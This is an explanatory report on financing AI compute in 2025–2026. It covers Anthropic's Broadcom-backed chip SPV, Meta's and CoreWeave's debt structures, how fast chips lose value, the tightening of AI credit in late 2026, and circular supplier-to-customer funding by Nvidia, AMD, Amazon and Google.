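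The buildings are much cheaper than the chips. If the subsidiaries repaid the $3.2 billion in equal payments over ten years, they would pay about $470 million a year, or $1.2 billion per gigawatt. The chips cost Anthropic roughly $8 billion a year for slightly more than a gigawatt. A building with a large power connection can hold several generations of chips, so its lenders are less exposed if one generation becomes obsolete early.

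### Other ways to divide the risk

Meta used an SPV for Hyperion, its data center in Louisiana. The SPV raised $27.3 billion, with private credit from the investment firm Blue Owl. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the project and Meta owns the rest. Meta's leases initially run for only four years, so lenders would normally worry that it might leave while they were still owed most of their money.

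Meta reduced that worry with a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost too much value, Meta has to pay part of the difference, up to a limit. Lenders therefore accepted an interest rate close to the one on Meta's own bonds. The debt is in the SPV's accounts rather than Meta's. The SPV owns buildings and power equipment but not chips, so Meta bears the whole risk that the chips it installs lose value early.

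CoreWeave borrows through subsidiaries and pledges the chips and customer contracts as collateral. Blackstone led one such loan of $7.5 billion in 2024. In a sponsored panel discussion published by The Information, CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said lenders will always have money for contracts with customers that have good credit ratings.

CoreWeave's debt includes that of its subsidiaries. As long as a customer has to pay whether or not it uses the chips, falling chip prices pose little risk to CoreWeave. When the contract ends, CoreWeave has to rent the chips out again at the market price at that time.

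Meta agreed to buy any capacity that Nebius, another neocloud, can't sell to other customers from the clusters in their deal. This makes it easier for Nebius to borrow because lenders trust Meta, and Nebius can still look for customers that pay more.

xAI's chip vehicle relied more on its owners' money. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that it would raise about $20 billion, with roughly $7.5 billion from shares and $12.5 billion from debt, to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. Shareholders would provide more than a third of the money, compared with about 2% in the Anthropic deal. If xAI defaulted at the start, the chips could lose more than a third of their value before lenders lost anything, even without a backstop.

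| Deal | Whose accounts carry the debt | Who loses if chips lose value early |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's TPUs | The SPV owned by Atlas | Anthropic while it pays; after a default, Atlas, then B lenders, then Broadcom |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf and its subsidiaries | The loan doesn't cover chips |
| Hyperion | The SPV owned mostly by Blue Owl funds | Meta, which provides its own chips |
| CoreWeave's loans | CoreWeave and its subsidiaries | The customer during its contract, then CoreWeave; lenders if CoreWeave can't pay |
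| xAI's chips | The SPV | xAI while it pays; after a default, the SPV's shareholders, then its lenders |

As with the hyperscalers' leases, an SPV's debt can be missing from the tenant's accounts even though the tenant's rent repays it.

### How long chips keep their value

Cloud companies commonly assume that AI chips last about six years, but some investors think they lose most of their value within three years. Cable networks last for decades, and The Information gives the shorter life of chips as one reason lenders hesitate to finance AI computing. In the panel discussion, Charles Fisher of the neocloud Lambda called that concern mistaken.

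Robbins argued that lenders worry too much, because CoreWeave still earns good returns on Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips, which came out in 2017 and 2020. But the investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that a useful life of two to three years is more realistic because Nvidia releases new chips so often, and that cloud companies overstate their profits by assuming longer lives. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, partly because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

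Robbins has a commercial interest in long chip lives, but rents rose about 30% in early 2026, which supports the view that older chips can stay useful for a long time. However, older chips hold their value when new ones are scarce, and a lender would have to sell them after a default, when there may be plenty of spare chips. No large AI developer has yet defaulted, so the price they would fetch in such a sale is untested.

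The next table uses the example of Anthropic's default again, with the assumption that the resale value of the $35.3 billion of racks falls in a straight line to zero over either six years or three.

| Default at the end of | Owed to A1 and A2 | Total debt | Racks' value, six-year life | Racks' value, three-year life | Broadcom pays, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $24.0 billion | $27.6 billion | $29.4 billion | $23.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
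| Year 2 | $18.0 billion | $20.7 billion | $23.5 billion | $11.8 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Year 3 | $12.0 billion | $13.8 billion | $17.7 billion | 0 | $12.0 billion |
| Year 4 | $6.0 billion | $6.9 billion | $11.8 billion | 0 | $6.0 billion |

If the chips last six years, selling them would repay every lender no matter when Anthropic defaults. If they last only three years, the B lenders would lose everything they are still owed, and Broadcom could have to pay as much as $12 billion.

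Technical progress alone could use up nearly all of the lenders' protection. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year and old racks sell for the same price per unit of computing power as new ones, a two-year-old rack would sell for 59% of its original price, just enough to repay all the debt. In practice, it would probably sell for less, because it would have fewer working years left and use more electricity per operation.

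As long as Anthropic pays its rent, the loan is repaid in five years even if the chips are worthless by then. A lender takes a bigger risk if the borrower still owes a large amount when the lease ends, because someone then has to find a new tenant for the old chips or a new lender to refinance them.

### Where the money comes from

Part of the money comes from people saving for retirement. Apollo owns Athene, an insurer that sells retirement savings products such as annuities, which savers pay into now in return for income later. Athene invests that money and was one of the buyers of the A2 notes. Banks bought the A1 notes.

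These loans suit an insurer like Athene because it knows roughly how much it will pay its customers each year, so it doesn't need all its money back at short notice. It can also earn more from private loans than from government bonds. If the notes pay 5.75% and Athene promises savers less than that, it keeps the difference. Pension funds also invest in this market through private credit funds, including those of Apollo and Blackstone.

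Savers are fairly well protected in this deal. Athene would lose money on the A2 notes only if Anthropic defaulted, the racks sold for too little and Broadcom couldn't pay the rest. Even then, Athene's own capital would absorb losses before its customers did. The bigger danger is that insurers buy many loans that depend on the same few AI companies, since several of those loans could then default together.

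Apollo also has several roles in the deal. Its funds led the loan, its Atlas unit owns the SPV, and its insurer, Athene, bought notes. That gives Apollo a reason to complete the deal even if the terms are poor for Athene's customers. Other investors took about half of the debt, according to Quartz, and had their own reasons to check the terms, which is a partial safeguard. But Morgan Stanley, which advised Broadcom and arranged the deal, also lent money to some of those investors, so they were not entirely independent of the deal's sellers.

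Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028. 张 estimates the possible chip purchases at $700 billion. Apollo managed about $1.03 trillion in March 2026, according to Broadcom (2026), and Blackstone managed nearly $1.4 trillion in October. The chip purchases would equal almost 30% of everything the two investment firms manage. Much of that money is in property, company shares and other investments, so the three companies will need many more lenders.

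Morgan Stanley forecasts that AI companies will raise $400 billion in US capital markets, and that this could rise to more than $1 trillion by 2028.

### Whether financing limits computing

In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its main evidence was that lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic didn't have to raise the full cost itself, because others could borrow against its promise to pay rent.

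Epoch AI also expects later loans to be easier to arrange. Investors now have contracts and prices to copy, and they will have a payment record once the chips start earning rent. The same basic design had already worked at five building sites, and developers' growing revenue should let them sign larger leases.

Most of the debt relied on a supplier's credit, which weakens this argument. Of the $49.7 billion borrowed for chips and buildings, only the $4.5 billion B tranche, or 9%, had no support from Broadcom or Google. Epoch AI recognizes this and makes its conclusion depend partly on suppliers' willingness to share the risk. The loans therefore show that investors trust Anthropic when a much richer company supports the debt, but are weaker evidence of what they would lend to Anthropic alone.

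Epoch AI also stresses that much of the financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. That point applies more to the buildings than to the chips, which account for about 70% of the total debt. Broadcom and Apollo agreed to the chip deal on June 8, after Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion.

The next large deal further supported Epoch AI's conclusion. In August, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that Broadcom was discussing another loan with Apollo and Blackstone. On October 26, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom chips that another new SPV will lease to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

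Broadcom's support covers an amount equal to the senior part of the new financing, about $43.5 billion or 69% of the total, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. That leaves up to $19.5 billion without a backstop, more than four times as much as in the June deal, where Broadcom supported 87% of the debt. Blackstone is the only provider of the committed part of this riskier layer, so the deal shows one large investor's confidence more than the whole market's.

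Broadcom also supports Anthropic through chip notes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes pay Anthropic's chip rent and that their 9% interest compounds instead of coming due in cash. At that rate, each dollar borrowed for rent grows to a debt of $1.54 after five years. If Anthropic relies heavily on such notes, its rent payments will be weaker evidence that its customers bring in enough money to cover the rent.

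Broadcom can't support every loan in the 20-gigawatt plan on the same terms. If the plan costs $700 billion and Broadcom covers the same share as in the two deals so far, its backstops would total about $480 billion to $590 billion. Its operations brought in $18.8 billion of cash in the first half of its 2026 fiscal year, so even the lower figure equals about 13 years of cash flow at that pace. Repayments would keep the amount at risk below the total, and developers are unlikely to default on everything at once. But the rating agency Moody's warned in October that Broadcom's risk would rise if it took on several such deals in a short time.

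The 20-gigawatt plan will probably require lenders to take more of the risk, other companies with strong credit to provide backstops, or the SPVs' owners to put in much more of their own money. Each option would be easier if Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and the first and third would probably raise Anthropic's rent.

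## What lenders charge, and the tightening of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies with strong credit could still borrow tens of billions of dollars at a time, but lenders wanted interest of 11% or more from some companies with weaker credit. Frontier developers depend on both groups, because many of the data centers they rent belong to smaller companies that borrow to build them.

### What sets the price

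Lenders base their interest rates on the yield on government bonds, which they treat as almost risk-free. *Credit Crunch* (Zitron, 2026) put the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds at about 5.33% in early October 2026. An AI company pays more, and the difference, called the spread, compensates lenders for the risk of not being fully repaid.

The spread depends heavily on the borrower's credit rating. The average bond from a speculative-grade company yielded 8.41% in mid-October, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have a median rating of AA−, far above speculative grade, and borrow at much lower rates.

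A weaker company can get a lower rate if a strong tenant has signed a lease that lasts long enough for the rent to repay the loan. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) describes how CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents the capacity to customers such as Meta and OpenAI for shorter periods. If rents fall before its own leases end, CoreWeave still owes its landlords the old amount. Some investors compare it to the office company WeWork, which had the same mismatch, though CoreWeave rejects the comparison.

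Lenders also charge less when they have a claim on something valuable. In June 2026, the site developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of bonds for a data center that CoreWeave rents. The rate was 7%, down from 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). CoreWeave sold its own unsecured bonds, also in June, at 9.675%. The companies differ in other ways, but investors evidently preferred a claim on one building's rent to an unsecured claim on CoreWeave.

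Chips are harder to borrow against than buildings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) explains that most credit investors prefer loans that run longer than a chip lasts. It cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in five years.

Finally, the price depends on how much AI debt lenders already own. Banks and funds limit how much they lend to one industry so that a slump there can't ruin them. The five hyperscalers accounted for only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, but more than 15% of new issues in the first months of 2026. AI companies issued 41% of new speculative-grade bonds, excluding bonds that refinanced old debt. Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* that credit strategists also complain about how little warning investors get of large sales.

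### What 15% does to the rent

Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion for a building and repays it in equal yearly payments. At an interest rate of i over n years, each payment is

loan × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

Over 15 years, the payment is $110 million at 7% interest and $171 million at 15%, or 56% more. If lenders require rent, after running costs, to be 1.3 times the payment, the rent net of those costs has to rise from $143 million to $222 million.

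A developer that has already signed a lease can't pass this increase on. Rent of $143 million would cover the loan payments only at interest rates up to about 11.5%. *银行撤退、债券折价* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, gives a limit close to this. A project that needs a return of 12% is barely worth building if the interest rate on its loan is nearly as high.

The interest rate matters less for chips. The yearly payment on a five-year, $1 billion loan rises by only 22%, from $244 million to $298 million, because most of it repays principal. The next table applies both repayment periods to a typical one-gigawatt data center that costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. It assumes that the owner borrows the whole $38 billion, repays $24 billion for hardware over five years and $14 billion for buildings over 15, and keeps no profit.

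| Interest rate | Yearly payment for hardware | Yearly payment for buildings | Rent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $5.9 billion | $1.5 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 10% | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 15% | $7.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $10.5 billion |

An increase in a landlord's interest rate from 7% to 15% therefore raises the rent by about 26%. Anthropic and OpenAI would pay the higher rent only on new contracts with landlords that borrow at such rates.

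### From June to December

AI companies borrowed $113 billion in June 2026, the most of any month that year, but only about $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. No AI company sold investment-grade bonds in the US market in September. Comparing September with June exaggerates the slowdown, however. AI companies borrowed $466 billion in the first nine months, or about $52 billion a month, so September was a little under half of the average.

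Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause and gave three reasons for it, only one of which concerns the cost of borrowing. Large companies had borrowed early in the year, new data centers faced trouble with permits, power and local politics, and rising interest rates forced some projects to renegotiate their terms.

Terms had started to worsen before September. Developers sold four speculative-grade data center bonds between July and the early autumn, and investors paid less than face value for all four, compared with only three of the previous ten. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data center for Meta, offered 7.875% interest and promised to repay part of the debt early, yet its $2.3 billion of bonds sold for 98.5 cents on the dollar. A year earlier, having Meta as the final user would probably have satisfied investors.

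Banks became more careful too. 董 names Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi, which had all led large loans for Oracle's and OpenAI's data centers. Ma reports that in late October a lending executive at a large European bank told Bloomberg the bank was close to its limit on lending to the technology sector. A bank can make room by selling existing loans to insurers and funds, but 金融界's *AI债务融资激增* (2026) reports that bankers were finding this harder.

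Delayed projects gave lenders another reason to worry. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large US data center projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. The research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned US capacity credible. Delays are expensive because interest builds up before any rent arrives. A one-year delay adds $110 million in interest on a fully drawn $1 billion loan at 11%.

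Oracle's New Mexico project shows how a delay can affect debt that seemed safe. When the power supply fell behind schedule, Oracle notified the developer that events outside its control might excuse or postpone its obligations. People familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would have to pay rent even without power. Still, some of the project's $18 billion of debt traded at about 84 cents on the dollar, according to Zitron.

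Companies with low credit ratings borrowed only $5 billion for AI in October, down from about $14 billion in September. Volta Infrastructure borrowed all of the October total, at a yield above 11%. 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expected this market to stay weak until the end of the year. The bank thought developers could still find lenders if they paid more for construction risk, repaid more of the loan before refinancing it or found tenants with better credit.

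Large companies returned to the market at the same time. Around the end of October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing and Microsoft raised $25 billion. Together with the $63 billion arranged for Anthropic's Broadcom chips, these deals total $128 billion, more than the whole industry borrowed in June. However, Morgan Stanley's count may leave out some of these loans. Meta's euro bond sale in November drew record orders. By early December, borrowing had recovered for companies with strong credit but showed little sign of recovering for others.

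### CoreWeave's bonds

CoreWeave's bonds became the best-known sign of the tightening. The yield on the bonds it had sold at 9.675% in June rose to about 15% by mid-October (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). CoreWeave's shares lost about a quarter of their value in a week. On November 6, a CoreWeave bond due in 2032 yielded more than 16% (Owen, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, 2026, summarizing a CNBC report). That bond pays 9.625% interest, so at a 16% yield it was selling for roughly 76 cents on the dollar.

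As with Meta's bonds, the interest on CoreWeave's existing debt is fixed, so the higher yield matters only when the company borrows again. Each $10 billion of new unsecured bonds at 15% would cost about $530 million more a year than at June's rate. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. Part of that was secured by chips and customer contracts, and rates on that kind of debt may have risen less.

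According to the New York Times, bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would fail to meet its obligations. A rough calculation shows how a bond's yield can imply such a number. At a yield of 15%, the spread over Treasury bonds is about 10 percentage points. If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, a yearly default risk of about 17% would produce expected losses equal to the spread. Over five years, that risk compounds to about a 60% chance of default.

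If lenders expected to recover only 20%, the same spread would imply a 49% chance of default. Both figures probably overstate the chance investors see, because part of the spread pays them for taking the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive called the fall in its bonds and shares irrational. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also defended CoreWeave, whose shares rebounded somewhat. Huang had a reason to reassure CoreWeave's lenders, because Nvidia sells it chips.

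### Who could still borrow

| Borrower | Whose credit supports the debt | What happened in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its own | Raised $25 billion |
| SpaceX | Its own | Raised $40 billion |
| SPV for Anthropic's chips | Broadcom, for about 69% | Arranged $63 billion |
| CleanSpark | Meta, as the final user | Raised $2.3 billion on worse terms than similar earlier deals |
| Volta Infrastructure | Not reported | Raised $5 billion at more than 11% |
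| CoreWeave | Its own | Its existing bonds yielded 15% to 16% |
| SB Energy | OpenAI, as its main customer | Put its share sale on hold |

When weaker borrowers lost access to credit, it was usually because borrowing had become too expensive. Early in the autumn, market participants said that no major deal had collapsed. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, reports that by November neoclouds had shelved some bond sales and banks wanted stricter terms even on loans that hyperscalers guaranteed.

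SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, may be in the most difficult position. It has contracts for $430 billion of future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, but it needs $174 billion to deliver on them and has not completed a data center. It can't easily raise that money by selling shares or borrowing until it shows that it can build.

### Too little capital, or a choice between borrowers

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, warned in October that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, said he had never seen such fierce competition for it. Huang said that neoclouds had enormous demand but little capital. Chip companies benefit when lenders are generous, so they have an interest in warning about a shortage of capital, but they also know which customers want chips and can't pay for them.

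Bank of America analysts held that capital was still ample for companies with investment-grade ratings and for projects backed by a supplier. On this view, lenders had become choosier but were not short of money. The hyperscalers' finances support this view, because their debt is small compared with their earnings, and Morgan Stanley considered them largely insensitive to higher interest rates.

Borrowing costs rose only slightly for strong borrowers. From the start of 2026 to early autumn, the spread on hyperscaler bonds increased by about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.04 points for investment-grade companies in general. On $100 billion of bonds, an extra 0.25 points costs $250 million a year, which these companies can easily afford. Strong borrowers would have to pay much more if capital were scarce for everyone, so the evidence through early December fits Bank of America's view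 better.

But lenders can sort borrowers this way only while the strong companies stay strong, and those companies are taking on more of the risk. In late October, the cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle against default rose to levels more common for speculative-grade borrowers. Analysts at Citadel Securities, a trading firm, weren't predicting a credit crunch. But 金融界 points out that AI companies still need trillions of dollars in debt over the next few years, and that the amounts technology executives expect to raise increasingly seem to exceed what asset managers are willing to take on.

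Meta's directors seem to share that concern. A committee of its board considered it prudent to raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market." If other large companies also borrow early, they will leave less capital for weaker ones.

### The August view after the tightening

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That has held up for the companies it was mainly about. The $63 billion for Anthropic's chips came less than two weeks after CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices, and Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November.

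Epoch AI also expected later loans to be easier to arrange, because investors could copy earlier contracts. Loans to site developers and neoclouds instead became harder to arrange. Higher interest rates, construction delays and the large amount of AI debt lenders already held outweighed the benefit of more experience with these deals.

Tighter lending to their computing suppliers could still limit frontier developers indirectly. Anthropic has a $45 billion deal with Nscale, a neocloud that had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned nearly 500,000. If Nscale's West Virginia project falls too far behind, Anthropic can leave the deal without owing anything for computing it never received, but it would have to find that capacity elsewhere. OpenAI has a similar but larger problem with SB Energy. So the August view is right about frontier developers' own ability to raise money,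 but too optimistic about that of some of their suppliers.

### What central banks and the IMF expect

Official estimates of AI borrowing rose quickly. In December 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected outside investors to provide about half, mostly as debt. In April 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) noted that some projections put the investment above $3.4 trillion by 2030.

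Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Bank of England expected them to issue more than $305 billion that year, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies.

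The Bank of England also put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Most of that is not debt. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that US Federal Reserve figures include more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts. In these totals, a dollar due in 15 years generally counts the same as a dollar due today, so they exaggerate the burden compared with ordinary debt.

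The institutions worry most about how losses would spread. BIS researchers call the SPV debt that hyperscalers keep off their balance sheets "shadow borrowing". If an SPV couldn't refinance its loans, a hyperscaler might have to pay out on a guarantee, and banks that had lent to the SPV could lose money too.

The private credit funds that lend to SPVs were already under pressure before the autumn. The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reports that Blue Owl, Apollo, Blackstone and others had limited how much investors could withdraw from such funds. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also estimated that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

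In October, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) described the IMF's review of 14 deals in which AI companies fund one another. The deals involved about $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a company that received this money got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue, their investments would lose value, and lenders' claims would become less secure.

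The Bank of England has tested a severe version of such a slump. In its July scenario, US shares fall 45% over six quarters and corporate spreads widen by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2%, about half because of higher borrowing costs. The Bank judged that UK banks could withstand this, since they had passed harsher tests. Spreads that much wider would add about $11 billion a year in interest on the $305 billion of hyperscaler bonds expected in 2026, less than a tenth of what the four larger companies earn in a quarter. A neocloud that has to refinance would have much more trouble.

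In July, the Bank of England reported that investors had "easily absorbed" hyperscaler bonds and that the small amount of AI debt limited the danger. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and considered stress more likely to spread. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, then recovered part of it, but the effects on other markets were limited.

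The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be raising interest rates around the world. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave large bond sales by technology companies as one reason for higher Treasury yields. If they are right, heavy borrowing by the strongest AI companies raises the benchmark rate used to price every other data center loan, even when lenders don't consider those projects any riskier.

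## When suppliers fund their own customers

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money, or helps it borrow, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Broadcom's and Google's promises to Anthropic's lenders are one form. Suppliers also buy shares in their customers, give customers shares in the supplier, and promise to rent any capacity a customer can't fill. These deals let developers and cloud companies order chips before end users have paid for them.

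### Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent, which states plans but usually isn't binding. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as each gigawatt came into use (OpenAI, 2025). If the systems cost $350 billion, as estimated from Tunguz's price per gigawatt, Nvidia would have funded less than a third of that cost.

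Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI shrank before it became a contract. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the two companies still had only the letter of intent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026)). In March, he said that Nvidia would invest $30 billion and that $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", because OpenAI planned to go public (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026)). The $30 billion was about a quarter of a $122 billion funding round.

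Nvidia then offered its credit instead of more cash. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) describes reports in July of a $250 billion guarantee for a data center campus in Ohio that SB Energy would build and OpenAI would rent. On August 17, Nvidia signed a smaller guarantee of up to $105 billion. Nvidia pays if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The guarantee takes effect as each lease starts and declines over 20 years. Lenders therefore can't rely on it during construction, and Nvidia probably had little at risk in December 2026, because SB Energy hadn't yet completed a data center.

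### Amazon and Google invest in a tenant

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. As of March 2026, these notes were converting into nonvoting preferred shares, and Amazon had an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium chips under a contract worth nearly $100 billion, according to press reports. Even if Amazon used the full option, its $13 billion investment would cover only about 13% of that contract.

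Amazon also gives Anthropic a credit line that grows as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic can repay what it borrows with shares, and the line stays open for 30 months after Anthropic's public offering, or until May 2029.

Amazon profits from Anthropic's rising valuation as well as from the rent Anthropic pays for compute. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion, mainly on its Anthropic shares. The gain was more than Amazon had invested in Anthropic, but it was not cash, and a fall in Anthropic's valuation could reverse it.

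Google agreed in October 2025 to provide Anthropic with up to a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. It owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents from that time. A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic doesn't necessarily get a say in how it spends its money, since Anthropic has a class of nonvoting shares that belong mainly to "strategic business partners".

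### AMD pays OpenAI in warrants

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages, as it deploys more chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the full set of warrants would be worth $96 billion.

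AMD doesn't give OpenAI any cash. OpenAI could sell the shares and spend the proceeds on chips, so the money would come from stock market investors, and AMD's existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. The warrants work much like a discount, and US accounting rules treat them as one, so AMD has to subtract their estimated value from the revenue it reports on these sales. A chipmaker that buys a customer's shares at a fair price doesn't make this deduction.

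### Nvidia promises to rent CoreWeave's spare capacity

In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't rent to other customers, through April 2032. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia announced a further $2 billion investment in CoreWeave in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and owned 10% of the company by November 2026. Nvidia also sells chips to CoreWeave, so it may end up renting back its own chips from a company it partly owns.

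Nvidia's $6.3 billion promise comes to about $1 billion a year over the whole contract, while CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion in June 2026. The promise would help if a few clusters stood empty, but it wouldn't make up for losing a large customer. Bond investors evidently agreed, since they wanted yields of 15% or more from CoreWeave that autumn despite Nvidia's support.

### One set of accounts for both companies

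Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in a customer, and the customer spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make, which gives the chipmaker a gross margin of 75%, about the same as Nvidia's. The last column of the table treats the two companies as one and cancels the payments between them.

| $ billion | Chipmaker | Customer | Both as one company |
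|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gross profit | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in cash | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Shares in the customer | 10 | – | 0 |
| Chips, at recorded cost | – | 10 | 2.5 |
| **Money from outside** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue even though it has received no outside money and has paid $2.5 billion to factories and memory makers. This is legal if the shares and chips are fairly priced, because a company combines its accounts only with those of companies it controls.

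If users then pay the customer $3 billion in the first year, the two companies will have reported $13 billion of revenue in total, of which only $3 billion came from outside. If the customer instead fails before earning anything, the chipmaker writes off its $10 billion of shares. Its overall loss is $2.5 billion, since it had already recorded a profit of $7.5 billion.

A supplier with a high margin can therefore fund customers cheaply, as long as it has chips to spare. When chips are scarce, the deal costs it the full $10 billion, because it could have sold the same chips to a buyer with its own money.

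If a bank instead lends the customer the $10 billion and the chipmaker guarantees the loan, the money comes from outside, and the chipmaker has $7.5 billion more cash after the sale. But the customer must repay the bank with interest, and if users don't eventually pay enough to cover that, the chipmaker has to make up the difference.

These deals can still be useful. A chipmaker with large profits can bear a loss that would bankrupt a young developer, and its support can bring construction forward by a year or more if the developer would otherwise have to wait for revenue. But somebody still bears the risk, as Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) notes in *Financing the AI Buildout*, writing that the financing arrangements behind data centers "transform rather than eliminate risk". The deals also can't replace revenue from end users, because electricity, staff and the next generation of chips all cost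 real money.

### How much demand suppliers pay for

Critics say this funding makes demand for AI chips look stronger than it is. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, warned in September 2025 that Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI would "clearly fuel circular concerns". The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) likewise says that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand there really is.

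As a rough upper limit, Nvidia's investments in its customers could have paid for about 30% of its sales in the year to July 2026. Its stakes in those customers grew from about $7 billion to $99 billion over that year, according to Francis in *Is there an AI bubble?*. Its sales were roughly $300 billion, if they rose steadily from $57.0 billion to $96.2 billion a quarter. The 30% limit assumes that the whole $92 billion increase in stakes was cash that customers spent on Nvidia's chips.

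The real share is probably much lower. Part of the increase came from rising valuations, and Nvidia also invests in companies such as power producers. But the estimate leaves out purchases that customers made with loans backed by Nvidia or another supplier.

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data center sales to hyperscalers were $60.1 billion in its most recent quarter, which ended in October. Those companies don't need Nvidia's money, though some of the chips were for renting to OpenAI and Anthropic. But sales to all other data center customers, including neoclouds, were $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. This group provided more than half of the growth in data center sales, and it includes the customers that rely most on suppliers for funding.

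Huang's defense is that Nvidia puts "a little bit of money in, and a lot of money comes back." That fairly describes Nvidia's cash flow, but it doesn't show where the returning money came from. OpenAI spends the funds it raises mainly on Nvidia's chips, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. If the money comes from other investors, Nvidia's sales still depend on those investors' willingness to keep funding its customers.

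A better defense is that end users now pay for much more of the computing. Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026, so what its customers pay now covers its compute bill.

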